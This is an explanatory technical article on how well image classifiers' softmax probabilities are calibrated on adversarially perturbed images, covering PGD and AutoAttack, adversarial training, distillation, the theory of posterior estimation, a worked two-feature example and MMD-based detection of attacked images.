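# Calibration of classifier probabilities on adversarial images, and what it means for distillation

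## Class probabilities, calibration, adversarial examples and distillation

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that sorts images into a fixed list of classes and computes a probability for each class. People use these probabilities to decide when a human should check a result, or to train a second, usually smaller network to imitate the first, a technique called distillation. The probabilities are useful only if they are roughly right, and that depends on the images. Someone who knows the network can alter an image so slightly that a viewer notices nothing while the network picks a wrong class, often with near certainty. Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, suspected that a network trained on ordinary images computes poor probabilities for altered images, that a network trained to withstand the alterations might do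 better, and that this matters when choosing which network to distil from.

Much of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, such as cat, dog and ship.

### From logits to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier computes one number per class, the logit $z_k$, which can have any size and either sign. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

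$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/t}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/t}}$$

Here $t$ is the temperature, which is 1 in normal use. For three classes (cat, dog, ship) with logits 2, 1 and 0, the softmax output at temperature 1 is 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the network picks "cat" with a confidence of 0.67. At temperature 2 the output flattens to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, and at temperature 30 the three numbers are almost equal. Their order stays the same, so temperature changes the confidence but not the chosen class.

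Training adjusts the network to lower the cross-entropy loss, which is $-\log p_y$ for an image with true class $y$. In the example, the loss is 0.41 if the picture shows a cat and 2.41 if it shows a ship. If all three logits are doubled, the network still picks "cat", but the loss falls to 0.14 if the picture shows a cat and rises to 4.14 if it shows a ship. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, pointed out that once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, training can lower the loss further just by making the network more confident.

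### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. If $\hat{y}$ is the predicted class, $y$ the true class and $\hat{p}$ the confidence, calibration means that $P(\hat{y} = y \mid \hat{p} = p) = p$ for every $p$. This probability depends on the distribution of images and labels, so the same network can be well calibrated on one set of images and poorly calibrated on another.

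The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $n$ predictions into groups $B_1, \dots, B_M$ of similar confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each group by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a network makes ten predictions. Six have confidence 0.9 and three of those are right, so the accuracy is 0.5 and the network is overconfident by 0.4. The other four have confidence 0.6 and three are right, so the accuracy is 0.75 and the network is underconfident by 0.15. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.30. The gap between overall mean confidence (0.78) and overall accuracy (0.6) is only 0.18, because the overconfidence and underconfidence partly cancel.

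A classifier can have a low ECE even if its outputs are far from the posterior class probability, $p(y|x)$, which is the probability of each class given a particular image. For example, a classifier that outputs 0.1 for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes on every image is useless, but it is right 10% of the time on a balanced test set and so has an ECE of zero. ECE also ignores every entry of the softmax output except the largest. Tang, Chen and Ho (2022) set out a stricter condition in *Neural Clamping*, under which the stated probability of every class, not just the chosen one, has to match its frequency. This condition seems more relevant to distillation, since the second network imitates the whole vector.

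In 2017 Guo and colleagues found that the networks of the time were markedly overconfident. A 110-layer ResNet had an ECE of 4.6% on CIFAR-10 and 16.53% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Temperature scaling was the simplest remedy and worked best on images. It leaves the trained network unchanged and picks the single value of $t$ that gives the lowest cross-entropy on images held out from training. This cut the two errors to 0.83% and 1.26% without changing any predicted class. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a 2021 follow-up, also used temperature scaling when comparing networks, because differences in their general level of confidence can hide other trends. But the method assumes that the held-out images and the later test images come from the same distribution, and an attacker has no reason to keep to that distribution.

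### Adversarial examples and attacks

Let $x$ be an image that a network classifies correctly as $y$. An adversarial example is an image $x'$ that the network assigns to some other class although no pixel value has changed by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$:

$$\max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon$$

On CIFAR-10, the attacker may usually change each brightness value by up to 8/255 of its range. Image files store each pixel's red, green and blue brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. The attacker may change all 3,072 values in an image at once.

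The best-known example is from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Their network classified a photograph as a panda with 57.7% confidence. After each pixel value was changed by about one step on the 0 to 255 scale, it classified the picture as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. They attribute this to many tiny changes adding up. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, shifting each input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the output by $\varepsilon m n$, and $n$ is in the thousands for images.

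Most work on the subject finds adversarial examples with projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed as the benchmark attack:

1. Start from a random point within the permitted distance of the original image.
2. Compute how the cross-entropy loss changes with each pixel value, and move every value by a fixed step (2/255, say) in the direction that raises the loss.
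3. Pull any value that has strayed beyond the limit back to it, then return to step 2, typically for 7 to 20 rounds.

PGD can fail when a network is too confident. If $p_y$ is extremely close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack stops moving. Croce and Hein (2020) showed in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that extreme overconfidence had made a defended CIFAR-10 network from 2019 look more robust than it was. An improved PGD that used the cross-entropy loss left the network's accuracy at 79.67%, while the full set of attacks reduced it to 40.22%.

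That set of attacks is AutoAttack, the stronger standard test. It combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes, one with the cross-entropy loss and one with a loss that stays the same when all logits grow by a common factor. The other two are FAB, which searches for the smallest change that causes an error, and Square Attack, a random search that needs no gradients. A network counts as correct on an image only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. Robust accuracy (accuracy on adversarial examples of a stated attack and size) was lower than published for all but one, and more than ten points lower for 13. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, a 2025 paper on fast training methods, still reports a gap for its own method, with 51.31% under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under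 AutoAttack.

AutoAttack remains the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust classifiers, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the perturbation limit of 8/255 is unrealistically large, since even simple detectors can pick out almost all the attacked images. This is an objection to the benchmark as a model of real attacks, but for calibration it mainly means that these images are statistically unusual even where they look normal.

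### Adversarial training

The main defence is to train on attacked images. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a min-max problem over the network's parameters $\theta$:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Bigr]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the permitted change $\delta$ that raises the loss $L$ the most. In practice, PGD approximates this change for each batch of training images, and an ordinary training step then lowers the loss on the altered batch. As the network changes, the attack has to start again. The label $y$ is always the original image's label, called the inherited label. Goodfellow and colleagues compared this to replacing the human labeller with a rule that copies labels from nearby points.

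The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained in this way got 87.3% of natural test images right and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. The same architecture with natural training got 95.2% of natural images right. Naturally trained networks usually have almost no robust accuracy, and the one that Goldblum and colleagues tested scored 0.0%. Results have improved considerably since. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench with ordinary ones. The most robust of the 98 reaches 93.6% on natural images and 75.28% under AutoAttack, while the best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5% on natural images. Even a very good robust network is therefore wrong on about a quarter of attacked images, so it matters whether its confidence drops when it is wrong.

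An early result suggested that confidence may not drop enough on adversarial images. In the 2014 experiments of Goodfellow and colleagues on handwritten digits, a naturally trained network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Adversarial training cut the error rate to 17.9%, but the average confidence in the remaining errors was still 81.4%. These confidence figures cover only errors, under a weak one-step attack, so they do not measure calibration.

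### Distillation

Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the softmax outputs of another, the teacher. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, argued that a teacher's small probabilities carry information that a plain label lacks. For example, a network is unlikely to mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but far less likely to mistake it for a carrot. A full probability vector used as a training target is called a soft label. In their test on handwritten digits, a small network made 146 errors when trained on plain labels alone and 74 when also trained on the soft labels of a larger network, which itself made 67.

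The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. With $S(x)$ for the student's output and $T(x)$ for the teacher's:

$$\mathrm{KL}(S(x), T(x)) = \sum_k T_k(x) \log \frac{T_k(x)}{S_k(x)}$$

Goldblum and colleagues also write the student first. Textbooks usually weight the sum by the distribution named first, but here the weights come from the teacher. This agrees with Hinton and colleagues, whose cross-entropy against soft labels differs from this sum only by a term that does not depend on the student.

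Suppose the teacher's logits for the earlier cat picture are 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and ship. A student with logits 2, 0 and 1 gives "cat" the same probability, so its cross-entropy on the plain label equals the teacher's, 0.41. But the student swaps the teacher's probabilities for dog and ship, so the divergence between them is 0.15 instead of zero.

A confident teacher's soft labels hardly differ from hard labels, so distillation divides the logits of both networks by a temperature $t$ above 1 during training. This shrinks the gradients by a factor of about $t^2$, and multiplying the loss by $t^2$ compensates. Goldblum and colleagues used a temperature of 30 on CIFAR-10 and, in most experiments, no hard labels. At that temperature, the targets are far too flat to be calibrated probabilities. Hinton and colleagues showed that at high temperatures the student is in effect matching the teacher's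 logits, up to a constant. If the match is good, the student has the teacher's confidence, including any overconfidence, once the temperature returns to 1.

### The conjecture

In section 4, Goldblum and colleagues started from the idea that a classifier trained with cross-entropy estimates posterior class probabilities on the distribution of its training data. Because attacked images may follow a different distribution, they suspected that a teacher trained on natural images "would be poorly calibrated for estimating posterior probabilities" on attacked ones, and that an adversarially trained teacher "might provide a more accurate estimate". Any of the three claims in this passage could be wrong independently of the others. Goldblum and colleagues offered this reasoning as motivation for distillation experiments, which measured the students' accuracy but not the teachers' calibration.

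Average cross-entropy on natural images is lowest when a classifier's outputs equal the true class probabilities for those images. This doesn't directly constrain its outputs for other images, which could be inaccurate but don't have to be on this argument alone.

Adversarial images differ from natural ones in that each combination of network and attack produces its own distribution, so there is no single adversarial distribution on which to check calibration. For example, PGD and AutoAttack can leave the same network with quite different accuracies. A statement about calibration on adversarial images is incomplete unless it specifies the network under attack, the attack, and what counts as the correct label.

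A teacher's better probabilities on attacked images can help a student directly only if training uses the teacher's outputs on those images. Ordinary distillation does not use them, and neither does the method Goldblum and colleagues later proposed, which gives the attacked image to the student and the natural one to the teacher. An adversarially trained teacher could still be the better choice for reasons unrelated to its calibration under attack, so more robust students would not by themselves confirm the suspicion that this calibration helps.

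## Why softmax outputs estimate class probabilities only where the training data lie

The idea that a classifier trained with cross-entropy estimates posterior class probabilities dates from around 1990, when many researchers still read network outputs as yes-or-no answers that should be close to 0 or 1. In *Probabilistic Interpretation of Feedforward Classification Network Outputs*, Bridle (1990) proposed treating the outputs as class probabilities, using a softmax output layer and a probability-based score for training. In *Neural Network Classifiers Estimate Bayesian a posteriori Probabilities*, Richard and Lippmann (1991) gave short proofs that the posterior class probabilities minimise both squared error and cross-entropy. Their cross-entropy proof assumes a separate yes-or-no output for each class. Bridle's companion paper, *Training Stochastic Model Recognition Algorithms as Networks*,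 covers softmax, and the derivation below fills in the steps of that paper's argument.

### The derivation

Let $p(x)$ be the density of images in the training distribution, $p(k|x)$ the posterior probability of class $k$, and $q_k(x)$ the network's softmax output for that class. An image $x$ has label $k$ with probability $p(k|x)$, and the loss is then $-\log q_k(x)$. The expected loss is

$$L(q) = \int p(x) \sum_k p(k|x)\,\bigl[-\log q_k(x)\bigr]\,dx$$

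Adding and subtracting $\log p(k|x)$ inside the brackets splits this into two terms:

$$L(q) = \int p(x)\, H(x)\,dx \;+\; \int p(x)\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(x),\, p(\cdot|x)\bigr)\,dx$$

Here $H(x) = -\sum_k p(k|x)\log p(k|x)$ is the entropy of the label given the image. Its average over images, the conditional entropy, measures how ambiguous the images are and does not depend on the network. The KL term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence used in the distillation loss, with the true probabilities in place of the teacher's.

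The divergence is never negative. Since $\log a \le a - 1$ for any positive $a$,

$$-\mathrm{KL} = \sum_k p(k|x) \log\frac{q_k(x)}{p(k|x)} \;\le\; \sum_k \bigl(q_k(x) - p(k|x)\bigr) = 0$$

with equality only if $q_k(x) = p(k|x)$ for every class. (If some classes have probability zero, the sum on the right runs over the others and can only be smaller.) The expected loss is therefore at its minimum when the softmax output equals the posterior "almost everywhere", meaning for all images except perhaps a set whose total probability under the training distribution is zero.

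For example, suppose a certain kind of blurry picture shows a cat 70% of the time and a dog 30%. The best output is 0.7 and 0.3, with an average loss of 0.611 on these pictures. A network that outputs 0.9 and 0.1 has an average loss of 0.765, and the difference of 0.154 is the divergence.

The factor $p(x)$ in front of the divergence limits what this result can guarantee. The network can output anything where $p(x)$ is zero without changing its expected loss, and almost anything where $p(x)$ is tiny with little effect on it. If the blurry pictures make up one in 100,000 images, the overconfidence on them adds about 0.0000015 to the expected loss, and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 would more likely than not include none of them.

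### What real training does instead

The derivation assumes unlimited data, because it averages over the whole distribution. It also assumes that the network can represent the posterior at every image and that training finds the lowest possible loss.

Richard and Lippmann tested how much this matters on artificial problems with a single number as input, where they knew the true posteriors. With 4,000 examples per class, a network with 24 hidden units followed the true curves closely. The estimates got worse when they cut the data to 1,000 examples per class, or the network to four hidden units. Accuracy was also fairly sensitive to the step size used in training.

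Modern image classifiers have plenty of capacity but too little data to determine a posterior. A training set normally contains each image once, with one label. If we treat the training set as the distribution, the derivation still holds, but the "posterior" for each image is 1 for its label and 0 for every other class. A network that can fit every image separately lowers its training loss by pushing the probability of each image's label toward 1, even for a blurry image labeled "cat" that could well show a dog.

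The gradient makes this concrete. As Bridle showed, the derivative of the loss with respect to a logit is the softmax output minus the target:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_k}\bigl(-\log q_y\bigr) = q_k - \mathbf{1}[k = y]$$

If the same image appeared many times with different labels, these derivatives would average to $q_k - p(k|x)$, and training would settle at the posterior. With a single label, the derivative for the correct class is $q_y - 1$, which is always negative because a softmax output never reaches 1, so training keeps raising that logit. *A priori estimates for classification problems using neural networks* (2020) states formally that when every input has one fixed label, cross-entropy has no minimiser, so the loss can always go lower.

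Real training runs stop long before the logits become infinite, and many include weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which limits the logits' growth. But networks still drift towards certainty in practice. Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 and found that, late in training, its cross-entropy on test images rose while its test error fell from 29% to 27%, so its probabilities got worse even as it classified more images correctly. In their experiments, deeper and wider networks had a higher ECE, and more weight decay lowered it, though they did not claim causality.

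Networks of the same depth trained on the same dataset can differ a lot in how overconfident they are. For an uncalibrated 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues reported an ECE of 16.53%, while Tang and colleagues measured 10.7% in 2022.

The 2017 pattern also no longer holds in general. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) compared 326 published models on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. More accurate models tended to have lower calibration error, the reverse of what Guo and colleagues had seen in older models. However, the paper does not list accuracy among the properties significantly correlated with calibration error. For 14 convolutional networks, training on a larger version of ImageNet reduced the average calibration error from 0.0048 to 0.0026. These figures combine ECE with a second measure, so they can't be compared with the 2017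 percentages, and they don't separate overconfidence from underconfidence.

Vision-language models did much worse, at 0.0337 compared with 0.0044 for the corresponding ordinary networks. These models classify an image by comparing it with the class names, and they weren't trained on ImageNet's labels, so the derivation gives no reason to expect their outputs to match class frequencies on ImageNet. Other differences between the two groups may also contribute to the gap.

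So the first part of Goldblum and colleagues' reasoning is right as an idealisation. Real networks only approximate the posteriors on natural images, and the errors can be large, so a naturally trained network's outputs can't be assumed correct even before an attack.

### What decides the outputs elsewhere

A network computes an output for every possible image. Where no training data constrain that output, it depends on the network's architecture and on which of the many possible solutions training finds.

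In simulations, Richard and Lippmann trained three kinds of model on the same data with the same squared-error loss, and all three did worst where inputs were rare. In those regions, the ordinary network gave the best estimates, and models built from high-order polynomials behaved erratically. The outputs of radial basis function (RBF) networks, which add up bell-shaped bumps centred near the data, fell to zero whatever the true probabilities were.

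Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a much stronger result for the usual kind of image classifier. Most such networks apply the function $\max(0, t)$, called a ReLU, after each layer. The argument goes as follows:

1. A network made of ReLUs and linear layers divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions with flat sides. Within each region the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant, $Vx + a$.
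2. Take any input $x$ and multiply it by a growing factor $\alpha$. Because the regions are convex and there are finitely many of them, the scaled input eventually enters one region and stays there.
3. In that region, the gap between the logits of classes $k$ and $j$ is $\alpha\,(v_k - v_j)\cdot x$ plus a constant, where $v_k$ is the row of $V$ for class $k$. For the class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$, the gap to every other class grows without limit.
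4. The softmax output for that class therefore tends to 1.

The proof requires the rows of $V$ to differ from each other, which is almost certain in a trained network. It holds for almost every starting input. Temperature scaling doesn't prevent the high confidence. With two classes and a logit gap that grows by 2 for each unit of $\alpha$, the confidence reaches 0.99995 at $\alpha = 5$. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2 only delays this until $\alpha = 10$.

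By contrast, the logits of an RBF network with a softmax output all go to zero far from the training data, so the probabilities approach $1/K$ for $K$ classes. Hein and colleagues also proved this, for networks trained with the same cross-entropy loss.

The ReLU theorem doesn't directly cover images because pixel values have an upper limit, which the scaled inputs soon exceed. On CIFAR-10, a random noise image typically had to be scaled by a factor of 8.1 to reach 99.9% confidence. But even after the scaled values were forced back into the permitted range, 99.9% of the resulting images had a confidence above 95%. The theorem doesn't guarantee this experimental result.

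The scaling result applies even less to adversarial examples. Multiplying a random CIFAR-sized image by 8.1 moves it about 130 times as far, in Euclidean distance, as the largest change that the 8/255 limit allows. The effect of an attack depends on how steeply the logits change close to the natural image. As long as the image stays in one linear region, an attack of size $\varepsilon$ can change the gap between two logits by at most $\varepsilon \sum_i |V_{ki} - V_{ji}|$. This bound can be large when the sum runs over 3,072 pixel values, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' account of adversarial examples, but its size depends on the trained weights. A network could therefore, in principle, be overconfident far from the data but not near it, or the reverse.

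Hein and colleagues illustrated the second case by training CIFAR-10 networks in three ways. The first was normal training. The second added noise images to every batch and penalized the network for confidence on them. The third did the same, but first used PGD to alter the noise images to raise the network's confidence. The table gives each network's mean confidence on different kinds of image.

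| Images | Normal training | Noise added | Attacked noise added |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| CIFAR-100 (other classes) | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| Attacked CIFAR-10 test images | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.633 |

All three networks misclassify between 8.4% and 8.9% of the natural CIFAR-10 test images and are about equally confident on those images. On noise, however, one network has a confidence of 0.825 and the others 0.100, the lowest value possible with ten classes. Adding plain noise to the training data removed the overconfidence on noise but left the network fully confident on attacked test images.

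Training on attacked noise lowered the confidence on attacked test images to 0.633, although the training included no attacked photographs. The attack was strong, with a limit of 0.1, about three times the usual 8/255. Mean confidence alone does not measure calibration, but the result suggests that training can change a network's outputs near natural images without much effect on its outputs for the natural images themselves. Neither kind of noise training made any real difference on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look like the training images but belong to other classes.

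### Why calibration does not carry over to other data

Calibration can also fail on images that are common in the training distribution if a new distribution contains them in different proportions. Suppose a network has a confidence of 0.8 on two equally large groups of images, and is right 100% of the time on the first group and 60% of the time on the second. It is right 80% of the time overall, so it is calibrated. On a new dataset that contains only the second group, it is overconfident by 0.2, even though the images and their posteriors haven't changed. If the network had learned the posteriors, its confidence would have been 1.0 on the first group and 0.6 on the second, and it would have stayed calibrated on any mixture of the two.

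Temperature scaling can't separate the two groups either, since it divides every image's logits by the same number. Take a two-class network whose logits always differ by 2, and whose confidence is therefore 0.88. If it is right on 80% of natural images, a temperature of 1.44 calibrates it by lowering its confidence to 0.80. If it is right on only 60% of another set of images with the same logits, it would need a temperature of 4.93. If it is right on 40% of them, no temperature is high enough, because the larger of two probabilities can't be less than 0.5. With ten classes the minimum is 0.1, so a network with 0% accuracy under attack has an ECE of at least 0.1 at any temperature.

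A simple formula can correct the outputs when only the frequencies of the classes change and the images within each class stay the same. Richard and Lippmann divide each output by the class's frequency in training, multiply it by the new frequency, and rescale the results to sum to one. Suppose a network trained on equal numbers of cats, dogs and ships outputs 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 for a picture, and ships become ten times as common as either animal. The corrected probabilities are 0.37, 0.13 and 0.50. This works only if the original outputs were accurate posteriors. The formula doesn't apply to an attack, because an attack changes the images within each class.

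For most real shifts, no one knows the correction in advance. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran a large benchmark of existing methods for estimating uncertainty on shifted data. According to *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* (2021), this and related work found that the estimates get significantly worse under shift, even for methods that work on data like the training set. The 2021 paper proposes estimating how far the data have shifted by comparing the network's outputs with those on deliberately corrupted images, then adjusting the calibration accordingly.

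Much of this research used artificial corruptions such as blur and noise. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, studied shifts that arise in practice. They trained 420 models on eight tasks, with shifts such as mammograms from a different scanner, tissue samples with a different stain and wildlife photographs from other places. For single models, calibration under shift improved most when the researchers fitted the temperature, or a similar correction, on ordinary held-out images plus a few unrelated pictures of textures. Several methods designed for shifted data were not necessarily much better than simpler ones. Networks fine-tuned from large pretrained models were better calibrated than networks trained from scratch, on both familiar and shifted data.

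Improving calibration under shift often worsened it on the original distribution. We would expect this with temperature scaling, because in the two-class example the right temperature for one set of images is wrong for the other. Roschewitz and colleagues also discuss an earlier suggestion to fit the correction on randomly altered images, but object that this can work only as far as the alterations resemble the shift that later occurs.

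The same objection applies more strongly to attacks. A new scanner changes images in ways unrelated to the network's weaknesses, whereas an attack is designed to exploit them. Results on ordinary distribution shift are good evidence that calibration on natural images doesn't transfer automatically, but a poor guide to how large the error will be under attack.

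## How the distribution of adversarial images differs from natural images

Goldblum and colleagues wrote only that the distribution of attacked images "may differ" from that of natural images. For a naturally trained network, accuracy is enough to show that it does. Their ResNet-18 classified 94.75% of natural test images correctly and none of them under a 20-step PGD attack. The network was the same both times, so the joint distribution of images and labels must have changed, and the old and new distributions can overlap by at most about 5%. But accuracy doesn't show whether the attacked images are unusual in themselves or are statistically ordinary images whose labels no longer go with them in the usual way. A network's probabilities can be wrong for either reason.

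### The adversarial distribution

Take a natural image $x$ with label $y$. An attack adds a change $d(x, y)$ to the image and leaves the label alone:

$$(x, y) \;\mapsto\; (x + d(x, y),\; y)$$

The adversarial distribution is the distribution of these new pairs when the original pairs come from the natural distribution. The function $d$ depends on the network, the attack and the permitted size $\varepsilon$. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) defines attacked data using an ideal attack, which solves the inner maximization of adversarial training exactly. PGD solves it only approximately, and because PGD starts from a random point, two runs on the same image usually give slightly different results.

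Under this definition, the distribution includes images on which the attack fails and images that the network misclassified before the attack. Experimenters often use a narrower set. Gao and colleagues, for example, kept only attacked images whose originals the network had classified correctly. Selecting images this way changes the distribution and the network's accuracy on it.

The attack moves images to places where natural images may be rare, so the density of the inputs changes. This would be a covariate shift if $p(y|x)$ stayed the same, but the attack uses the label, which changes $p(y|x)$ as well.

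The blurry picture from earlier shows a cat 70% of the time and a dog 30%. If many copies of it exist, each with its own label, the attack changes the copies labelled "cat" to make "cat" less likely and those labelled "dog" to make "dog" less likely, so the two groups move in different directions. If no other images land in the same places, someone who knows the attack can tell the label of each attacked copy with certainty, which nobody could do for the original. An attacker who doesn't know the labels can use the network's predictions instead. All the copies then move together and keep their 70:30 split.

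Finally, because $d$ depends on the network's weights, each update in adversarial training also changes the distribution of images used for the next update. In distillation, when a teacher classifies images crafted against its student, the distribution of those images depends on the student's weights rather than the teacher's.

### An example with two features

We can calculate all of this exactly if we replace images with two numbers. Let the label $y$ be +1 or −1, equally often. Given the label, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and normally distributed:

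- $x_1$ has mean $2y$ and standard deviation 1.
- $x_2$ has mean $0.5y$ and standard deviation 0.25.

Each feature's mean is two standard deviations from zero, so the two features are equally informative. The attacker may shift each feature by up to 1, which is half the mean of $x_1$ but twice the mean of $x_2$.

For a normal feature with mean $my$ and standard deviation $s$, the log-odds of +1 against −1 are

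$$\frac{(x+m)^2 - (x-m)^2}{2s^2} = \frac{2mx}{s^2}$$

This gives $4x_1$ for the first feature and $16x_2$ for the second, so the natural posterior has log-odds $4x_1 + 16x_2$. With unlimited natural data, cross-entropy training would produce this classifier, which is perfectly calibrated. For inputs with label +1, its log-odds have mean 16 and variance 32, so it is right 99.8% of the time.

Since both weights are positive, the attack lowers both features if the label is +1 and raises both if it is −1. At full strength, the means become $y$ and $-0.5y$, and the standard deviations stay the same. The formula now gives correct log-odds of $2x_1 - 16x_2$. The second feature is as informative as before, but it points to the opposite label. Smaller shifts give intermediate results:

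| Permitted shift | Correct log-odds | Accuracy of the natural classifier | Its mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $4x_1 + 16x_2$ | 99.8% | 0.998 |
| 0.25 | $3.5x_1 + 8x_2$ | 97.4% | 0.984 |
| 0.5 | $3x_1$ | 85.6% | 0.944 |
| 1 | $2x_1 - 16x_2$ | 24.0% | 0.925 |

At full attack strength, accuracy is far lower but confidence has hardly changed. The classifier is even more likely to be wrong when it is more confident. If it outputs log-odds of $L$ under this attack, the correct log-odds given that output are $-L/4$. The classifier is therefore right 44% of the time when it is 73% confident ($L = 1$), and 27% of the time when it is 98% confident ($L = 4$). Temperature scaling would need a temperature of −4 to calibrate it.

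At the point $(1, -0.5)$, which is the average attacked input with label +1, the posterior probability of +1 is 0.018 among natural inputs and 0.99995 among attacked inputs. Natural inputs do occur around this point, though they are about 90 times rarer there than at the centre of either class. A classifier that sees only the two features gives a single probability at this point, so it can't be correct for both distributions.

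### Training against the attack in the example

Someone who knows the attack could use $2x_1 - 16x_2$, which is right on 98.7% of the attacked inputs. But this rule is right on only 18.6% of natural inputs, and it has its own adversarial distribution. An attacker who targets it lowers $x_1$ and raises $x_2$ when the label is +1, and the rule is then right on fewer than one in a million inputs.

If training fitted each new distribution completely before the next attack, the correct log-odds would keep alternating between $2x_1 - 16x_2$ and $2x_1 + 48x_2$. Adversarial training instead takes small steps and crafts new attacks after each one. The weight on $x_2$ then shrinks toward zero, and the classifier's log-odds approach $2x_1$.

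No classifier, however complicated, has a lower worst-case loss than this. The proof takes two steps:

1. An attacker can always shift $x_1$ by 1 against the label and $x_2$ by exactly 0.5. The mean of $x_2$ is then zero for both labels, so $x_2$ carries no information and the correct log-odds are $2x_1$. Against this attacker, every other classifier has at least as high a loss.
2. The worst attack on the classifier $2x_1$ moves $x_1$ in the same way, and the classifier ignores $x_2$. Its worst-case loss is therefore the same as its loss against the attacker in step 1.

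Under its own attack, this robust classifier is right 84.1% of the time with a mean confidence of 0.84, and it is calibrated at every level of confidence. It is underconfident on natural inputs, where it is right 97.7% of the time but has a mean confidence of only 0.94, because the correct natural log-odds given $x_1$ alone are $4x_1$, twice what it outputs.

The robust classifier is calibrated even on attacks made against it, but it does not compute the full posterior. Its attacker gains nothing by changing $x_2$, and if $x_2$ is unchanged, the correct log-odds given both features are $2x_1 + 16x_2$. The classifier gives the correct probability given $x_1$ alone and ignores the information in $x_2$.

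The example is therefore consistent with what Goldblum and colleagues suspected about both kinds of network. However, it assumes unlimited data, a perfect attack and a feature that a small shift can reverse. Whether images have such features has to be tested empirically.

### Testing whether two sets of images differ

A two-sample test takes two sets of inputs, without labels, and checks whether they could come from the same distribution. Most of the work on attacked images uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It relies on a kernel $k(a, b)$, a measure of similarity that is close to 1 for similar inputs and close to 0 for very different ones. With $x, x'$ drawn from one distribution and $z, z'$ from the other,

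$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\bigl[k(x, x') + k(z, z') - 2k(x, z)\bigr]$$

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is zero if inputs are as similar across the two distributions as within them. To judge whether a measured value is large, the tester pools the two sets of inputs, splits the pool at random many times and recalculates the MMD each time. If the original value exceeds 95% of the random ones, the tester concludes that the distributions differ. When the distributions are the same, this threshold gives a false alarm about 5% of the time. The test's power is the share of real differences it detects.

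The two-feature example shows how such a test can fail. The attack swaps the two classes' means of $x_2$, 0.5 and −0.5, which leaves the overall distribution of $x_2$ unchanged. A test on $x_2$ alone therefore can't detect the attack, however much data it uses. A test on both features can, because the attack changes their correlation from 0.80 to −0.63.

*On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues, 2017) applied the MMD test to handwritten digits, Android malware and medical data. In most cases, the test found a difference between attacked and clean inputs in all 200 repetitions with 50 attacked inputs. It needed 100 for an attack that changed about 20 pixels of each digit. Even with 500, it did not detect an attack on decision trees that changed about one pixel per digit.

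The measurements also show that a large distance does not necessarily indicate an attack. On the digits, the MMD between unmodified training and test images was 0.105. A strong one-step gradient attack raised it to 0.603, mirroring the images raised it to 0.306, and blurring them raised it to 1.021.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, found that the test did not work on the colour photographs in CIFAR-10. Gao and colleagues got the same result when they repeated the experiment with six attacks. They attributed the failure to the kernel, which compared raw pixels and treated all differences alike. Two photographs of different cats differ far more in their pixels than a photograph and its attacked version do.

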